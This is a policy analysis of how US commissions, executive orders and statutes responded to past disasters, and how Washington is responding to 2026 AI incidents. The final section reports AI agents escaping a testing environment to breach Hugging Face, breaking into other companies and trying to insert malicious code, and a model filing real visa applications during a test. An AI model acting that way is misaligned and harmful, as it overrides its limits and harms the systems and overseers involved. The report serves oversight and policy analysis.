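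*Policy Shock*, a collection of ten case studies edited by Balleisen and colleagues, reaches a similar view and emphasizes the variety of responses. The 13 American cases vary nearly as much within one country. In a 2014 presentation, Balleisen listed factors that separate significant change from cosmetic change, including the severity of the harm, clear villains and victims, a persuasive story, whether the public feels the danger applies to them, and the government's investment in reforms that opponents had previously blocked. Only the last is easy to observe before a disaster. For AI, it means looking at which bills and agency plans have stalled and who in the government still wants them.

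## How many commission recommendations were carried out

The publicity around an investigative commission's report can win support for a stalled plan that officials had ignored. But most commissions can only advise. The commissions on closing military bases were an exception, because the president and Congress had to accept or reject their proposals without changing them.

The president can set up a commission alone, as Carter did after Three Mile Island and Obama did after Deepwater Horizon. Congress can also create one by law, as it did with the 9/11 Commission and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The leaders of both parties then usually share the appointments, according to political scientist Jordan Tama's commentary in Good Authority, *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*.

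### Three sets of recommendations

The Kemeny Commission made 44 recommendations, and Carter rejected the one to abolish the NRC. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many the government eventually carried out. Counting them would be hard because one recommendation could have many parts. The eleven recommendations in the chapter on the regulator, *Commission Recommendations*, have 30 lettered parts in total.

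That chapter still allows a rough comparison. Three of the eleven recommendations dealt with the agency's organization, and none took effect as written. Carter rejected or scaled back the first two, and the expert committee on reactor safeguards got a weaker right to propose rules than Kemeny's panel wanted. Several operational proposals did better. The panel called for approved state and local emergency plans as a condition of licensing, accredited training for operators, and more on-site inspections. All three happened in some form, although the industry's own body, INPO, accredited the training.

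The record is more precise for the 9/11 Commission, which made 41 recommendations in July 2004. Its ten former members then formed a private group, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, to press for them. In December 2005, the group's *Final Report on 9/11 Commission Recommendations* graded the government on each one.

| Part of the report card | A or B | C | D or F | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
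| Homeland security and emergency response | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Institutions of government | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Foreign policy and nonproliferation | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| All 41 recommendations | 13 (32%) | 9 (22%) | 17 (41%) | 2 (5%) |

These grades only roughly match "enacted", "partly enacted" and "ignored". An F could mean that nobody had acted, as with the proposal to publish the total intelligence budget. But a B could mean either that Congress had acted, as when it created the post of director of national intelligence, or that "all the hard work" was still ahead, as with a plan for faster security clearances.

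The grades also went out of date quickly. The former commissioners noted that two of their five Fs would rise, one to a C and one to an A, if Congress passed pending bills. In 2007 Congress addressed the problem behind a third F by requiring the government to publish the total intelligence budget.

Seven former members of the oil spill commission set up a similar group, Oil Spill Commission Action, with one employee and foundation funding. They graded broad categories and the main actors instead of individual recommendations, so their work doesn't show what percentage of the recommendations were carried out. In April 2012, fifteen months after the commission's report, they gave the Obama administration a B, the oil industry a C+ and Congress a D, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says* (2012). A year later the administration still had a B,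 while the industry had risen to a B- and Congress to a D+, as Taylor (2013) reported in *Former spill commissioners have ‘major concern’ with Congress’ inaction*.

Congress's small improvement came from the RESTORE Act of 2012, which directed 80% of the Clean Water Act fines from the spill to the Gulf region. In Oil Spill Commission Action's *Assessing Progress* (2013), the former commissioners credited Congress with carrying out that one recommendation. Congress had not followed their recommendations to raise the limit on companies' liability, make the industry pay for its own regulation, or write the new bureaus into law.

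The industry's grade depended partly on luck. The group marked the industry down in 2012 because of three spills in the previous year, then raised the grade after a year without a major spill, although many of the safety improvements were already under way in 2012. Grades also depended on who gave them. In its *2012 Offshore Drilling Report Card*, the environmental group Oceana gave government and industry six Fs and three Ds for the commission's nine categories of recommendations. It left out the recommendations that it thought would do little for safety.

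### Which kinds of change fared worst

Sorting the recommendations by kind shows more than the totals do.

| Kind of change | 9/11 Commission, December 2005 | Oil spill commission, April 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical and operational | B for biometric checks on foreign visitors; F for checking air passengers against watch lists | New rules on barriers inside wells; equipment for capping a blowout ready in the Gulf |
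| Money | F for dividing security grants by risk; D for screening bags and cargo, mainly for lack of funds | Larger budget for the safety bureau in 2012, then cuts; no law to make the whole program pay for itself |
| Congress's own committees | B for new homeland security committees; D for intelligence oversight | No reported change |
| Who is in charge | B for the intelligence director and the National Counterterrorism Center; D for the privacy board | No independent safety authority; no law to make the new bureaus permanent |

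Recommendations to change Congress's own committees have the worst record. Both commissions wanted clear responsibility in each chamber, and neither got it. The B for the homeland security committees looks generous, since the former commissioners said the department's leaders still reported to "too many bosses". They also complained that the intelligence committees had little power over the agencies because the armed services committees and the defense spending subcommittees kept so much of it. Few voters follow committee reform, so senior members had little reason to give up influence.

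A one-time increase in funding for drilling oversight was easier to get than lasting funding. BSEE, the safety bureau, received a 36% budget increase for 2012, but by April 2013 it and the other agencies that oversaw drilling faced across-the-board cuts. By then, inspection fees and reimbursements covered about two-thirds of BSEE's costs, close to what the commission wanted, but the other agencies had no such income.

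After Deepwater Horizon, recommendations for technical changes were carried out most often, largely because the Interior Department and the companies could make them without Congress. After September 11, they were carried out no more often than other recommendations, because many required several agencies to cooperate or Congress to pay.

Recommendations about who should be in charge had the most uneven results. Congress adopted a weaker form of the 9/11 Commission's central proposal, an intelligence director. Carter rejected the Kemeny Commission's central proposal, and Congress never created the offshore safety authority that the oil spill commission recommended. Three cases are too few for a base rate, but they suggest that a commission's call for a new AI agency would not settle who is in charge.

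The oil spill case also shows how an unfinished reform can be reversed. In Oil Spill Commission Action's *Assessing Progress* (2012), the former commissioners accepted that the Interior Department had good budgetary and operational reasons for not making the two offshore bureaus fully independent, but they asked Congress to make the bureaus' separation permanent by law. Congress never did, so in 2026 the interior secretary was able to merge them by order.

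### Reports that came too late

A commission can influence only the decisions that are still open when it reports.

| Commission | Created by | Time from disaster to report | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | President | 7 months | The industry had begun to organize INPO |
| Oil spill | President | 9 months | Salazar had ordered the break-up of the MMS, and the Senate had dropped its bill |
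| Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission | Congress | 28 months | Congress had passed the Dodd-Frank Act |
| 9/11 | Congress | 34 months | Congress had passed the Patriot Act and created the TSA and the Department of Homeland Security |

The clearest example is the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in May 2009 with six members chosen by Democratic leaders and four by Republicans. It missed its legal deadline in December 2010, and a commentary from the Hoover Institution, a conservative research institute, described it as "essentially disintegrating". It reported in January 2011, six months after the Dodd-Frank Act became law, and the four Republican appointees refused to endorse its findings.

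Congress could act without the financial crisis commission's report because the Treasury had published a detailed plan in June 2009 and legislators had their own explanations of the crisis. But they therefore wrote the law before the official inquiry could test those explanations. In the wider sample, statutes took a median of 19 months. If Congress created a commission after an AI disaster and it worked as slowly as the commissions on finance and terrorism, it would probably report after the main law had passed.

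A late report can still matter if something important is unresolved, as the leadership of the intelligence agencies was in 2004.

### Two systematic studies

The most careful case for commissions is Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), which covers all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. To measure their influence, Tama checked whether the government had adopted each commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also asked 209 interviewees, including commission members, their staff and officials, to rate a commission's effect on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large).

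The median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33. After controlling for other possible influences, Tama found that commissions had more effect if they responded to a disaster or scandal, if the executive branch created them, or if they had a narrow mandate. He argues that a crisis puts pressure on politicians to change something. Executive commissions can start sooner and tend to be less divided. Tama finds it ironic that commissions appointed after a crisis, often to deflect pressure, produce more reform than those meant to change policy.

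Scholars who reviewed the book accepted most of this but questioned the scores. In Holsti, Dahl and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (2012), Loch Johnson notes that the number of interviews per commission ranged from two to twenty, with a median of six. He had worked for the Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence, which scored 2.78, and thought it had done more than a terrorism commission that scored 3.08. Tama reports that the government had adopted none of the terrorism commission's main recommendations a year and a half later. Many of Tama's interviewees had served on commissions, so they had reason to think well of commissions.

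Amy Zegart, another political scientist, reached a much bleaker conclusion about the 1990s. For *Spying Blind* (2007), her book on the CIA and the FBI before September 11, she collected twelve studies of intelligence and counterterrorism published between 1991 and the attacks. Six came from bipartisan commissions, three from think tanks and three from within the government. They made 514 recommendations, and she traced what had happened by September 11 to each of the 340 that concerned intelligence.

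| Result | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully carried out | 35 | 10% |
| Partly carried out | 30 | 9% |
| Carried out to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

Even the 10% figure makes the agencies' record look better than it was. According to Zegart (2007), in the blog post *9/11*, most of the recommendations that agencies fully carried out were calls for further study. She found that 84% of the 340 recommendations dealt with four problems, including poor information sharing, that the inquiries after September 11 blamed for the failure to stop the attacks. Zegart acknowledges that her count treats good and bad ideas alike and that some panels aimed for what was possible while others proposed an ideal. But counting every recommendation kept her from using hindsight to select only the warnings that proved right.

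In his reply to the reviewers, Tama explains why the two studies differ. Zegart asked whether agencies had carried out a recommendation, while he asked only whether the government had adopted it. Most of her panels also worked without a crisis, while few of his most successful ones did. The studies are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that the same advice is much more likely to succeed after a disaster. The Kemeny Commission had made a similar complaint about nuclear power. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader's *Assesment of J. Kemeny’s Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI* quotes its admission that many earlier safety recommendations had "limited impact".

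However, Congress can adopt a commission's recommendations without a crisis. Tama writes in a commentary for Good Authority that Congress put 25 recommendations from a cybersecurity commission into a single defense bill, which became law over President Trump's veto.

### Cause or endorsement

A reform that follows a commission's report may have been coming anyway, because a disaster can produce both the commission and the reform. Tama concedes that other experts or officials had already proposed most of what commissions recommend. The idea of an intelligence director dates back at least to a 1971 government study, and Lee Hamilton, the 9/11 Commission's vice chairman, had publicly supported it before the commission began work.

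The oil spill commission is the best evidence that a commission may only endorse changes already under way. In their 2012 report card, the former commissioners listed the separation of offshore leasing from safety regulation as a key step toward carrying out their recommendations. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar had ordered that separation about eight months before the commission issued its report, and the House had already passed many of the legislative changes it recommended. The commission's support didn't persuade the Senate to pass them, and the next House passed bills that went in the opposite direction.

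Other reforms, such as those at the FBI and the Justice Department, are harder to explain without a commission. In 2004 President Bush appointed a panel under Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, and Laurence Silberman, a Republican-appointed judge, to examine why intelligence agencies had wrongly believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Its 74 proposals included a national security service inside the FBI, with a budget subject to the new intelligence director, and a national security division in the Justice Department. Robert Mueller, the FBI director, opposed the first proposal, but Bush overruled him. Within a year the FBI had a national security branch and the Justice Department was getting its new division. Officials told Tama that the White House had not considered such large changes before the report.

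The national intelligence director is a mixed case. The idea was old, but Congress adopted it only after the 9/11 Commission reported, and did so within five months. The commission made the proposal the center of the debate and probably determined when Congress acted.

The Department of Homeland Security also came partly from the work of the Hart-Rudman Commission, which had finished before the attacks. The commission proposed a homeland security agency in early 2001, but the press and the new administration largely ignored it. After September 11, Senator Lieberman based his bill on the proposal. The Wilson Quarterly's *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011), also by Tama, quotes a congressional aide as saying, "If the commission hadn't existed, the department wouldn't exist." That may overstate the commission's role, since Bush decided most of what went into the department.

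Major reform can happen without a commission. Congress passed the Patriot Act, created the TSA and reformed the auditing of companies after Enron without waiting for one. Having a commission does not guarantee reform either. The Kemeny and oil spill commissions had all three advantages that Tama identified (a crisis, a president who had appointed them and a fairly narrow subject), but their main proposals about who should be in charge still failed. Tama's sample did not include either commission, and he warns in *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011) that his results may not apply fully outside national security.

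The evidence suggests that commissions seldom invent reforms, but they can choose among existing ideas, speed one up and help a president overrule the agencies that object. *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, a later article by Tama, notes in its abstract that the reforms commissions inspire often centralize policy making, which makes commissions useful to presidents who want more power over agencies. The intelligence director, the FBI's new branch and the stronger NRC chairman fit this pattern. Strengthening the chairman was the part of the Kemeny Commission's advice on management that Carter was willing to use. The failed proposal for an offshore safety authority would have moved power away from a cabinet secretary. After an AI disaster, a presidential commission would therefore probably be more useful to a president who wanted control of AI policy than to supporters of an independent regulator.

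## Executive orders, reorganization plans and statutes

A president who wanted control of AI policy after a disaster could issue an executive order within days, but only a statute could give the government new legal powers over companies.

The table compares statutes, two kinds of order, reorganization plans and interagency agreements, under which one agency manages another's programs.

| Instrument | Time after a disaster | Money | New powers over companies | Independence from the president | Who can undo it |
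|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 18 days (the 2008 bank rescue) to 26 months | Can provide more | Yes | Fixed terms, limits on party membership, separate funding | Congress, by another statute |
| Executive order | Days or weeks | Existing funds | No | None | Any later president |
| Secretarial order | Weeks | The department's existing funds | No | None | Any later department head |
| Reorganization plan (until 1984) | Months | Existing funds | No | Occasionally fixed terms | Congress, or a later plan |
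| Interagency agreement | Weeks or months | Existing funds | No | None | The agencies that signed it |

### What a president can do by order

Two of President Harry Truman's orders during the Korean War show how far an executive order can reach. The Defense Production Act gave him power over prices and wages in September 1950, and within days he created an agency by executive order to exercise that power. In April 1952 he ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute authorized the seizure, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later.

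In October 2023, President Biden used the same 1950 act to order companies training the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Neither action required a new vote in Congress.

An office that a president creates without a statute often has to work by persuasion. Howell and Lewis give the example of the Fair Employment Practices Committee, which President Franklin Roosevelt created by order in 1941 to fight racial discrimination in the defense industries and paid for from discretionary funds. The committee could investigate complaints but not prosecute anyone, and a bill to let it issue binding orders died in a House committee the next year. Congress would not have created any civil rights agency at the time, so the alternative was to have no agency. Later presidents gave the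 committee's successors stronger powers.

Congress could refuse to fund such an office, but Howell and Lewis point out that legislators can't fight over every line of a huge budget, and many agencies therefore survive even though Congress would never have voted to create them.

The Education Department is a recent example of how much a president can move without a new law. *New GOP Bills Would Permanently Shift Ed. Dept. Programs to Other Agencies* (Klein, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had used 14 agreements to shift at least 148 of the department's programs and functions to six other cabinet departments. The education secretary still had the final say over all of them. In July 2026, House Republicans introduced ten bills that would permanently transfer many of the programs, along with the power to make decisions about them, but the bills needed Democratic votes to pass the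 Senate.

A president could use similar agreements to gather the government's AI testing staff in one place after a disaster. Legal authority would stay with the agencies that already had it, so a company could ask which official had actually made a decision about its model.

### What happened to 425 new agencies

Howell and Lewis took their 425 agencies from the government's official manual. They left out advisory commissions and research institutions, and counted an agency as new only if it had both a new name and different functions.

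| Instrument | Agencies | Independent commissions | Inside a cabinet department or the president's office | Average first budget (1992 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 180 | 19.0% | 55.9% | $4.1 billion |
| Executive order | 43 | 7.0% | 67.4% | $174 million |
| Secretarial order | 172 | 2.9% | 83.7% | $2.5 billion |
| Reorganization plan | 30 | 10.0% | 46.7% | $2.1 billion |

The budget figures cover only agencies with their own line in the federal budget, which leaves out more than half of those created by executive or secretarial order. The missing agencies were generally smaller, so the figures probably overstate the average budget of agencies created by order.

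Congress created about three-quarters of the independent commissions by statute, but only 42% of all the agencies. It required a balance of parties in 12% of the agencies it created, while no executive or secretarial order included such a requirement.

Agencies created by reorganization plans lasted longest on average in Howell and Lewis's data, at 18.6 years, partly because of when presidents created them. Presidents submitted no plans after 1980, so all 30 of these agencies were created at least 17 years before the data ended in 1997, while some of the others were created only two years before.

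Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, gives a better reason to expect some agencies to last. He found that close to 60% of the agencies created since 1946 had closed, but that those protected from presidential control lasted significantly longer. Such agencies tend to make decisions that most members of Congress can accept, so Congress has less reason to close them. But Congress can still close a protected agency, as it did with the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1985 and the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads and trucking, in 1995.

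Howell and Lewis also found that presidents created more agencies by their own action when the political views of members of Congress were further apart, both within each chamber and between the two. This was because a divided Congress struggles to pass laws or punish the president. Presidents created 1.5 to 2 more agencies a year under the most divided Congresses than under the least divided, compared with an average of 4.6 a year. They also created up to 2.5 more a year in wartime.

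"Divided" here describes legislators' opinions, not which party controls Congress. In most of the tests, a president who faced a Congress led by the other party appeared less likely to create agencies alone, perhaps because that Congress was less willing to fund them. The result was weaker in some tests. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, so a new White House AI office might then have more trouble getting money than in 2026.

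### Why reorganization plans disappeared

Reorganization plans once gave presidents an option between an executive order and an ordinary statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, presidents submitted more than 100 plans between 1932 and 1980, and most took effect. Nixon used one to create the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. The last was Carter's 1980 plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

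From 1949 onward, either chamber of Congress could block a reorganization plan by a simple vote, known as a legislative veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha*, which concerned an immigrant whom the House had voted to make deportable again. The Court ruled that Congress could change people's legal rights only if both chambers passed a measure and sent it to the president.

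Congress responded in 1984 by confirming the old plans in law, in case the ruling had cast doubt on them. It also required both chambers to approve any new plan before it took effect, under a faster process than for ordinary bills. That version of the power expired after about two months, and no president used it.

Later presidents tried to get the power back. In 2004 the House added it to the bill that created the director of national intelligence, but negotiators removed it, according to notes compiled by Douglas Lucas. President Obama asked for it in 2012, and the Congressional Research Service records that he wanted to begin by merging six business and trade agencies, but Congress did not agree.

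The latest attempt is the House's *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025*, which Republicans introduced in February 2025. The Oversight Committee approved it 23 to 20 the next month, according to PolicySoup's page tracking the bill. A Senate bill had the same aim. The office of Senator Mike Lee, Republican of Utah, argued that reorganization plans avoid the filibuster, which lets 41 senators block most bills. House Oversight Democrats called the House bill the "Dismantling Government Act" because it would remove limits that Congress had placed on earlier versions of the power.

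The text supports the Democrats' description. It would let a plan abolish programs that Congress had created by statute, and drop the old ban on abolishing independent regulators. It would also forbid any plan that increased the total number of federal workers or total spending, and keep the ban on creating a new freestanding agency. A president could use such a plan to merge existing AI offices inside a department. To give them more staff, he would have to cut jobs elsewhere in the same plan.

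The committee did not formally report the bill to the House until January 27, 2026, and another tracker, Congress Docket's *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025*, listed no later action as of June. The bill would revive the power only until December 31, 2026, so even if Congress had passed it, it could hardly have mattered by early December.

### The law on dismissing agency heads

The law that *Trump v. Slaughter* changed goes back to *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a postmaster, in which the Supreme Court ruled that the president could remove executive officials without the Senate's consent. The Court made an exception in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), over policy differences. It ruled unanimously that Congress could protect commissioners from such dismissals if their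 duties resembled those of a court or a legislature more than those of the president.

That distinction was the legal basis for the independent commissions that followed, but the Court later narrowed it. In 2010 it ruled that Congress could not give members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created after Enron, two layers of protection from removal. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it ruled five to four that Congress could not protect a single director who held substantial executive power from removal by the president. It struck down the protection but let the Bureau continue. A year later it applied the same reasoning to the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency.

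In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule to commissions with several members and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, when it investigates companies and punishes violations through its own proceedings, and when it sues in federal court. An AI regulator that could set safety standards and fine companies would do at least two of these things, so the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will.

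The justices disagreed about history and accountability. The majority relied on a 1789 debate in which the First Congress accepted that the president could dismiss department heads. The dissenters replied that the House had discussed only whether he had such a power, not whether Congress could limit it. Roberts also argued that voters know whom to blame when one elected person controls everyone who enforces the law. Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong" in her dissent, quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In her view, the ruling lets the president defy the laws he is supposed to carry out.

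The dissenters also argued that Congress gave the commissions broad powers because it expected them to be independent, and might not have given the same powers to the president. Roberts replied that the Court usually strikes out an invalid protection and leaves the rest of the law in place, though he left open whether it should do so in a future case. If Congress created a powerful AI commission and protected its members from removal, the Court might therefore strike out only the protection, leaving the president in control of powers that legislators had meant to keep from him.

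The Federal Reserve remains a partial exception. In a second decision the same day, *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four, according to Ballotpedia, to let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, keep her job while her lawsuit continued. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, explains that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case. The majority in *Slaughter* connected the Fed's possible special status to the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, a history that a new AI regulator would lack.

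The ruling may also affect ordinary staff. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law expert at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the majority made no exception for civil service protections, though other precedents still support them. If courts extended the ruling to civil servants, the engineers who tested AI models would be easier to dismiss.

### What "independent" can still mean

Congress can still put a commission outside any cabinet department, give its members staggered terms, and fund it with industry fees. But fixed terms now mainly limit how long members can serve, because the president can dismiss them early. Dismissing a respected scientist in the middle of an investigation might still hurt a president politically, depending on how much voters care.

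Bodies that do not enforce the law may still be able to be independent in the older sense. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and cited an earlier ruling that Congress can use powers to investigate and inform. The Government Accountability Office already works this way, and the president cannot dismiss its head. Congress could probably create a similar office to study AI accidents and publish its findings. The office could not fine a company or stop a release, and the Court has not settled how far such an office could go in demanding access to a model.

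President Trump had already narrowed the independence of the commissions with Executive Order 14215, the February 2025 order that made them send major rules to the White House for review. Since 1981 presidents had required this of executive-branch agencies but had generally exempted the independent ones. The order also had three other effects:

- The budget director could set performance standards for agency heads and adjust how agencies spent their money.
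- Agency staff could not adopt a legal interpretation that contradicted the president's or the attorney general's.
- Commission chairs had to consult the White House on their policies and priorities.

The order exempted the Fed's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks. Congress could pass a statute exempting an AI commission from White House review, but after *Slaughter* the president could still dismiss members who published a rule he opposed.

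Congress has tried to weaken this review before. Howell and Lewis recount that in 1986 Congress tried to cut the budget of the office that reviews rules, but relented after the White House appeared to make concessions. The first President Bush later moved some of the work to a council led by his vice president. In 1992 the House voted to stop paying the council's staff, but the Senate restored the funding after Bush threatened a veto.

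A future president could cancel the 2025 order with a signature, but only a new Supreme Court decision or a constitutional amendment could reverse *Slaughter*. Legislators who want an AI regulator to outlast a hostile president may therefore have to rely more on specific duties that courts can enforce, like those that have kept part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau running.

### Whether a crisis makes Congress hand over power

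The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that legislators would insist on detailed limits in an emergency. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), they compared the responses to September 11 and the 2008 financial crisis. In both, the executive branch had more information than Congress and could act faster. Legislators who delayed risked being blamed if things got worse, so they passed broad grants of power within weeks, and judges mostly did not intervene. The executive had made its choices before Congress or the courts could examine them closely.

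Posner and Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that legal limits do little to restrain a modern president, but that elections and public opinion do more. A president the public distrusts can't get much done, so he may accept limits voluntarily, for example by appointing members of the other party or agreeing to outside monitors. On this view, a president who lacked public trust might offer an independent AI panel in return for wider powers.

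Richard Pildes, another law professor, replied in a 2012 review, *Law and the President*, that law and politics are harder to separate than this, because presidents usually try to obey the law and the public often judges them partly by whether they do. The 2004 dispute over the National Security Agency's secret surveillance supports him, since President Bush changed the program when senior Justice Department officials prepared to resign over its legality. But Posner and Vermeule could answer that Bush had already run it for more than two years, and that most of it continued.

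Congress also bargained more than the theory suggests. It added oversight to the bank rescue, later restricted the Fed's emergency lending, and put expiry dates on parts of the Patriot Act, though it eventually made most of those parts permanent.

A bigger problem is that Posner and Vermeule chose two of the fastest cases. In the wider sample of disasters, Congress usually took more than a year to pass its main law, and sometimes never passed one. Their theory fits industrial accidents much less well than attacks and financial panics, in which delay may cause further harm within days. It also explains how much power Congress gives away better than it explains which agency receives it. In 2001 and 2008, much of the new power went to the FBI and the Treasury, which already had the staff to use it.

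## The 2026 AI incidents and Washington's response so far

By early December 2026, AI had not caused a disaster comparable to those in the sample. But several companies' AI agents, models that can act on a computer by themselves, had entered outside systems without permission. The Trump administration had begun to respond, mostly through actions a president can take without Congress.

### The incidents

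In July, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, lists other cases from the same months in which agents broke into other companies or tried to put malicious code into an open-source project.

A milder case came to light in October. During a test, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but it submitted the real one on a State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

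No regulator had an inspector in place to catch these events. The public learned of them from AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, independent researchers and government testers. California requires AI developers to report some incidents, but officials there said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold. OpenAI notified the European Union, whose rules don't require an independent investigation. The outside investigations were voluntary, and GovAI says their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

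It also became harder to tell which failures involved AI. In mid-November the commentator Zvi noted in *AI #195* that cyber incidents had risen again. Most of the affected organizations denied being attacked, and some blamed hastily installed software fixes or systems overloaded by AI.

### The federal response by date

| Date (2026) | Step | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|
| September 29 | White House accord with six companies | Voluntary agreement |
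| September 29 | Executive Order 14434 | Change of official terminology |
| September 30 | FTC official confirms an inquiry into AI companies | Investigation under existing powers |
| October 4 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Temporary panel |
| Mid-October | Three agencies publish practices for handling incidents | Voluntary guidance |
| November 5 | Justice Department announces its own task force | Internal memorandum |
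| December 3 | Companies agree on dates for carrying out the accord | Voluntary agreement |

Before these steps, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. In early August the White House met with the largest AI companies to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy.

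The FTC inquiry covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to the official who confirmed it to Reuters. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

The accord is the most detailed of the September measures. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI. Each company promised internal safety controls, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the auditor's findings, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no agency can punish a company for breaking it. Its text suggests that Congress might later write the steps into law.

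Offshore drilling companies also hire their own auditors, but those reports go to a regulator, while reports under the accord go to the company's board. The accord also didn't create a common inspection body like the nuclear industry's INPO, so nobody compares companies' results.

Executive Order 14434 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents and defined the new term to cover the same technologies. It transferred no authority. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the change as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the president's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to propose a definition that Congress could put into statute. This is the only part of the order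 that could have legal effects.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Force in a social media post about twelve weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Its chair is Jay Clayton, whom Trump had made director of national intelligence in August. The vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the government's main center for testing AI models. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

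The Force must report within 120 days, by about February 1, 2027. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Force's charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". The Force can therefore help agencies use the powers they have, but it can't create a power to license or block a model. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force is also supposed to consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Requiring this of every developer would probably take a statute.

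Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. Without a statute, a president could dissolve it at least as easily as the interior secretary merged the offshore bureaus.

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Force told AI developers to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, before it had a process for receiving the reports. It held its first formal meeting in mid-October and put Michael in charge of designing that process. It also asked the president's outside science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of AI models, according to *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. The next day the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the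 NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training of advanced models.

Clayton has described a tougher role than the charter gives the Force. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says that companies are responsible if their products hack someone and that the Force is considering mandatory reporting. For now, the Force depends on companies to come forward, as Anthropic did.

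Two other changes have given the White House and senior appointees more influence over existing agencies. One is the Justice Department's task force, which coordinates the department's AI cases and is its main contact with the Force. According to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation or before they bring charges.

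Officials at the Commerce Department's testing center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Some critics fear that the White House could alter or bury the center's findings. Others think the connection could bring more money to the center, which has $10 million a year and no permanent director.

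The Force's latest known step was a December 3 meeting with the companies that had signed the accord. The White House said the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and, by January 31, to set minimum standards for internal controls and aim for a first board committee review, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Force will therefore have little evidence about how the audits work when it writes its report.

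That week also showed how much the government relies on agencies that predate the Force. AI companies had made discoveries that could weaken some encryption, and the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the national cyber director's office issued the joint government statement on them, according to Zvi's *AI #197*. At the December 3 meeting, the Force's members repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat.

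### Congress after the November elections

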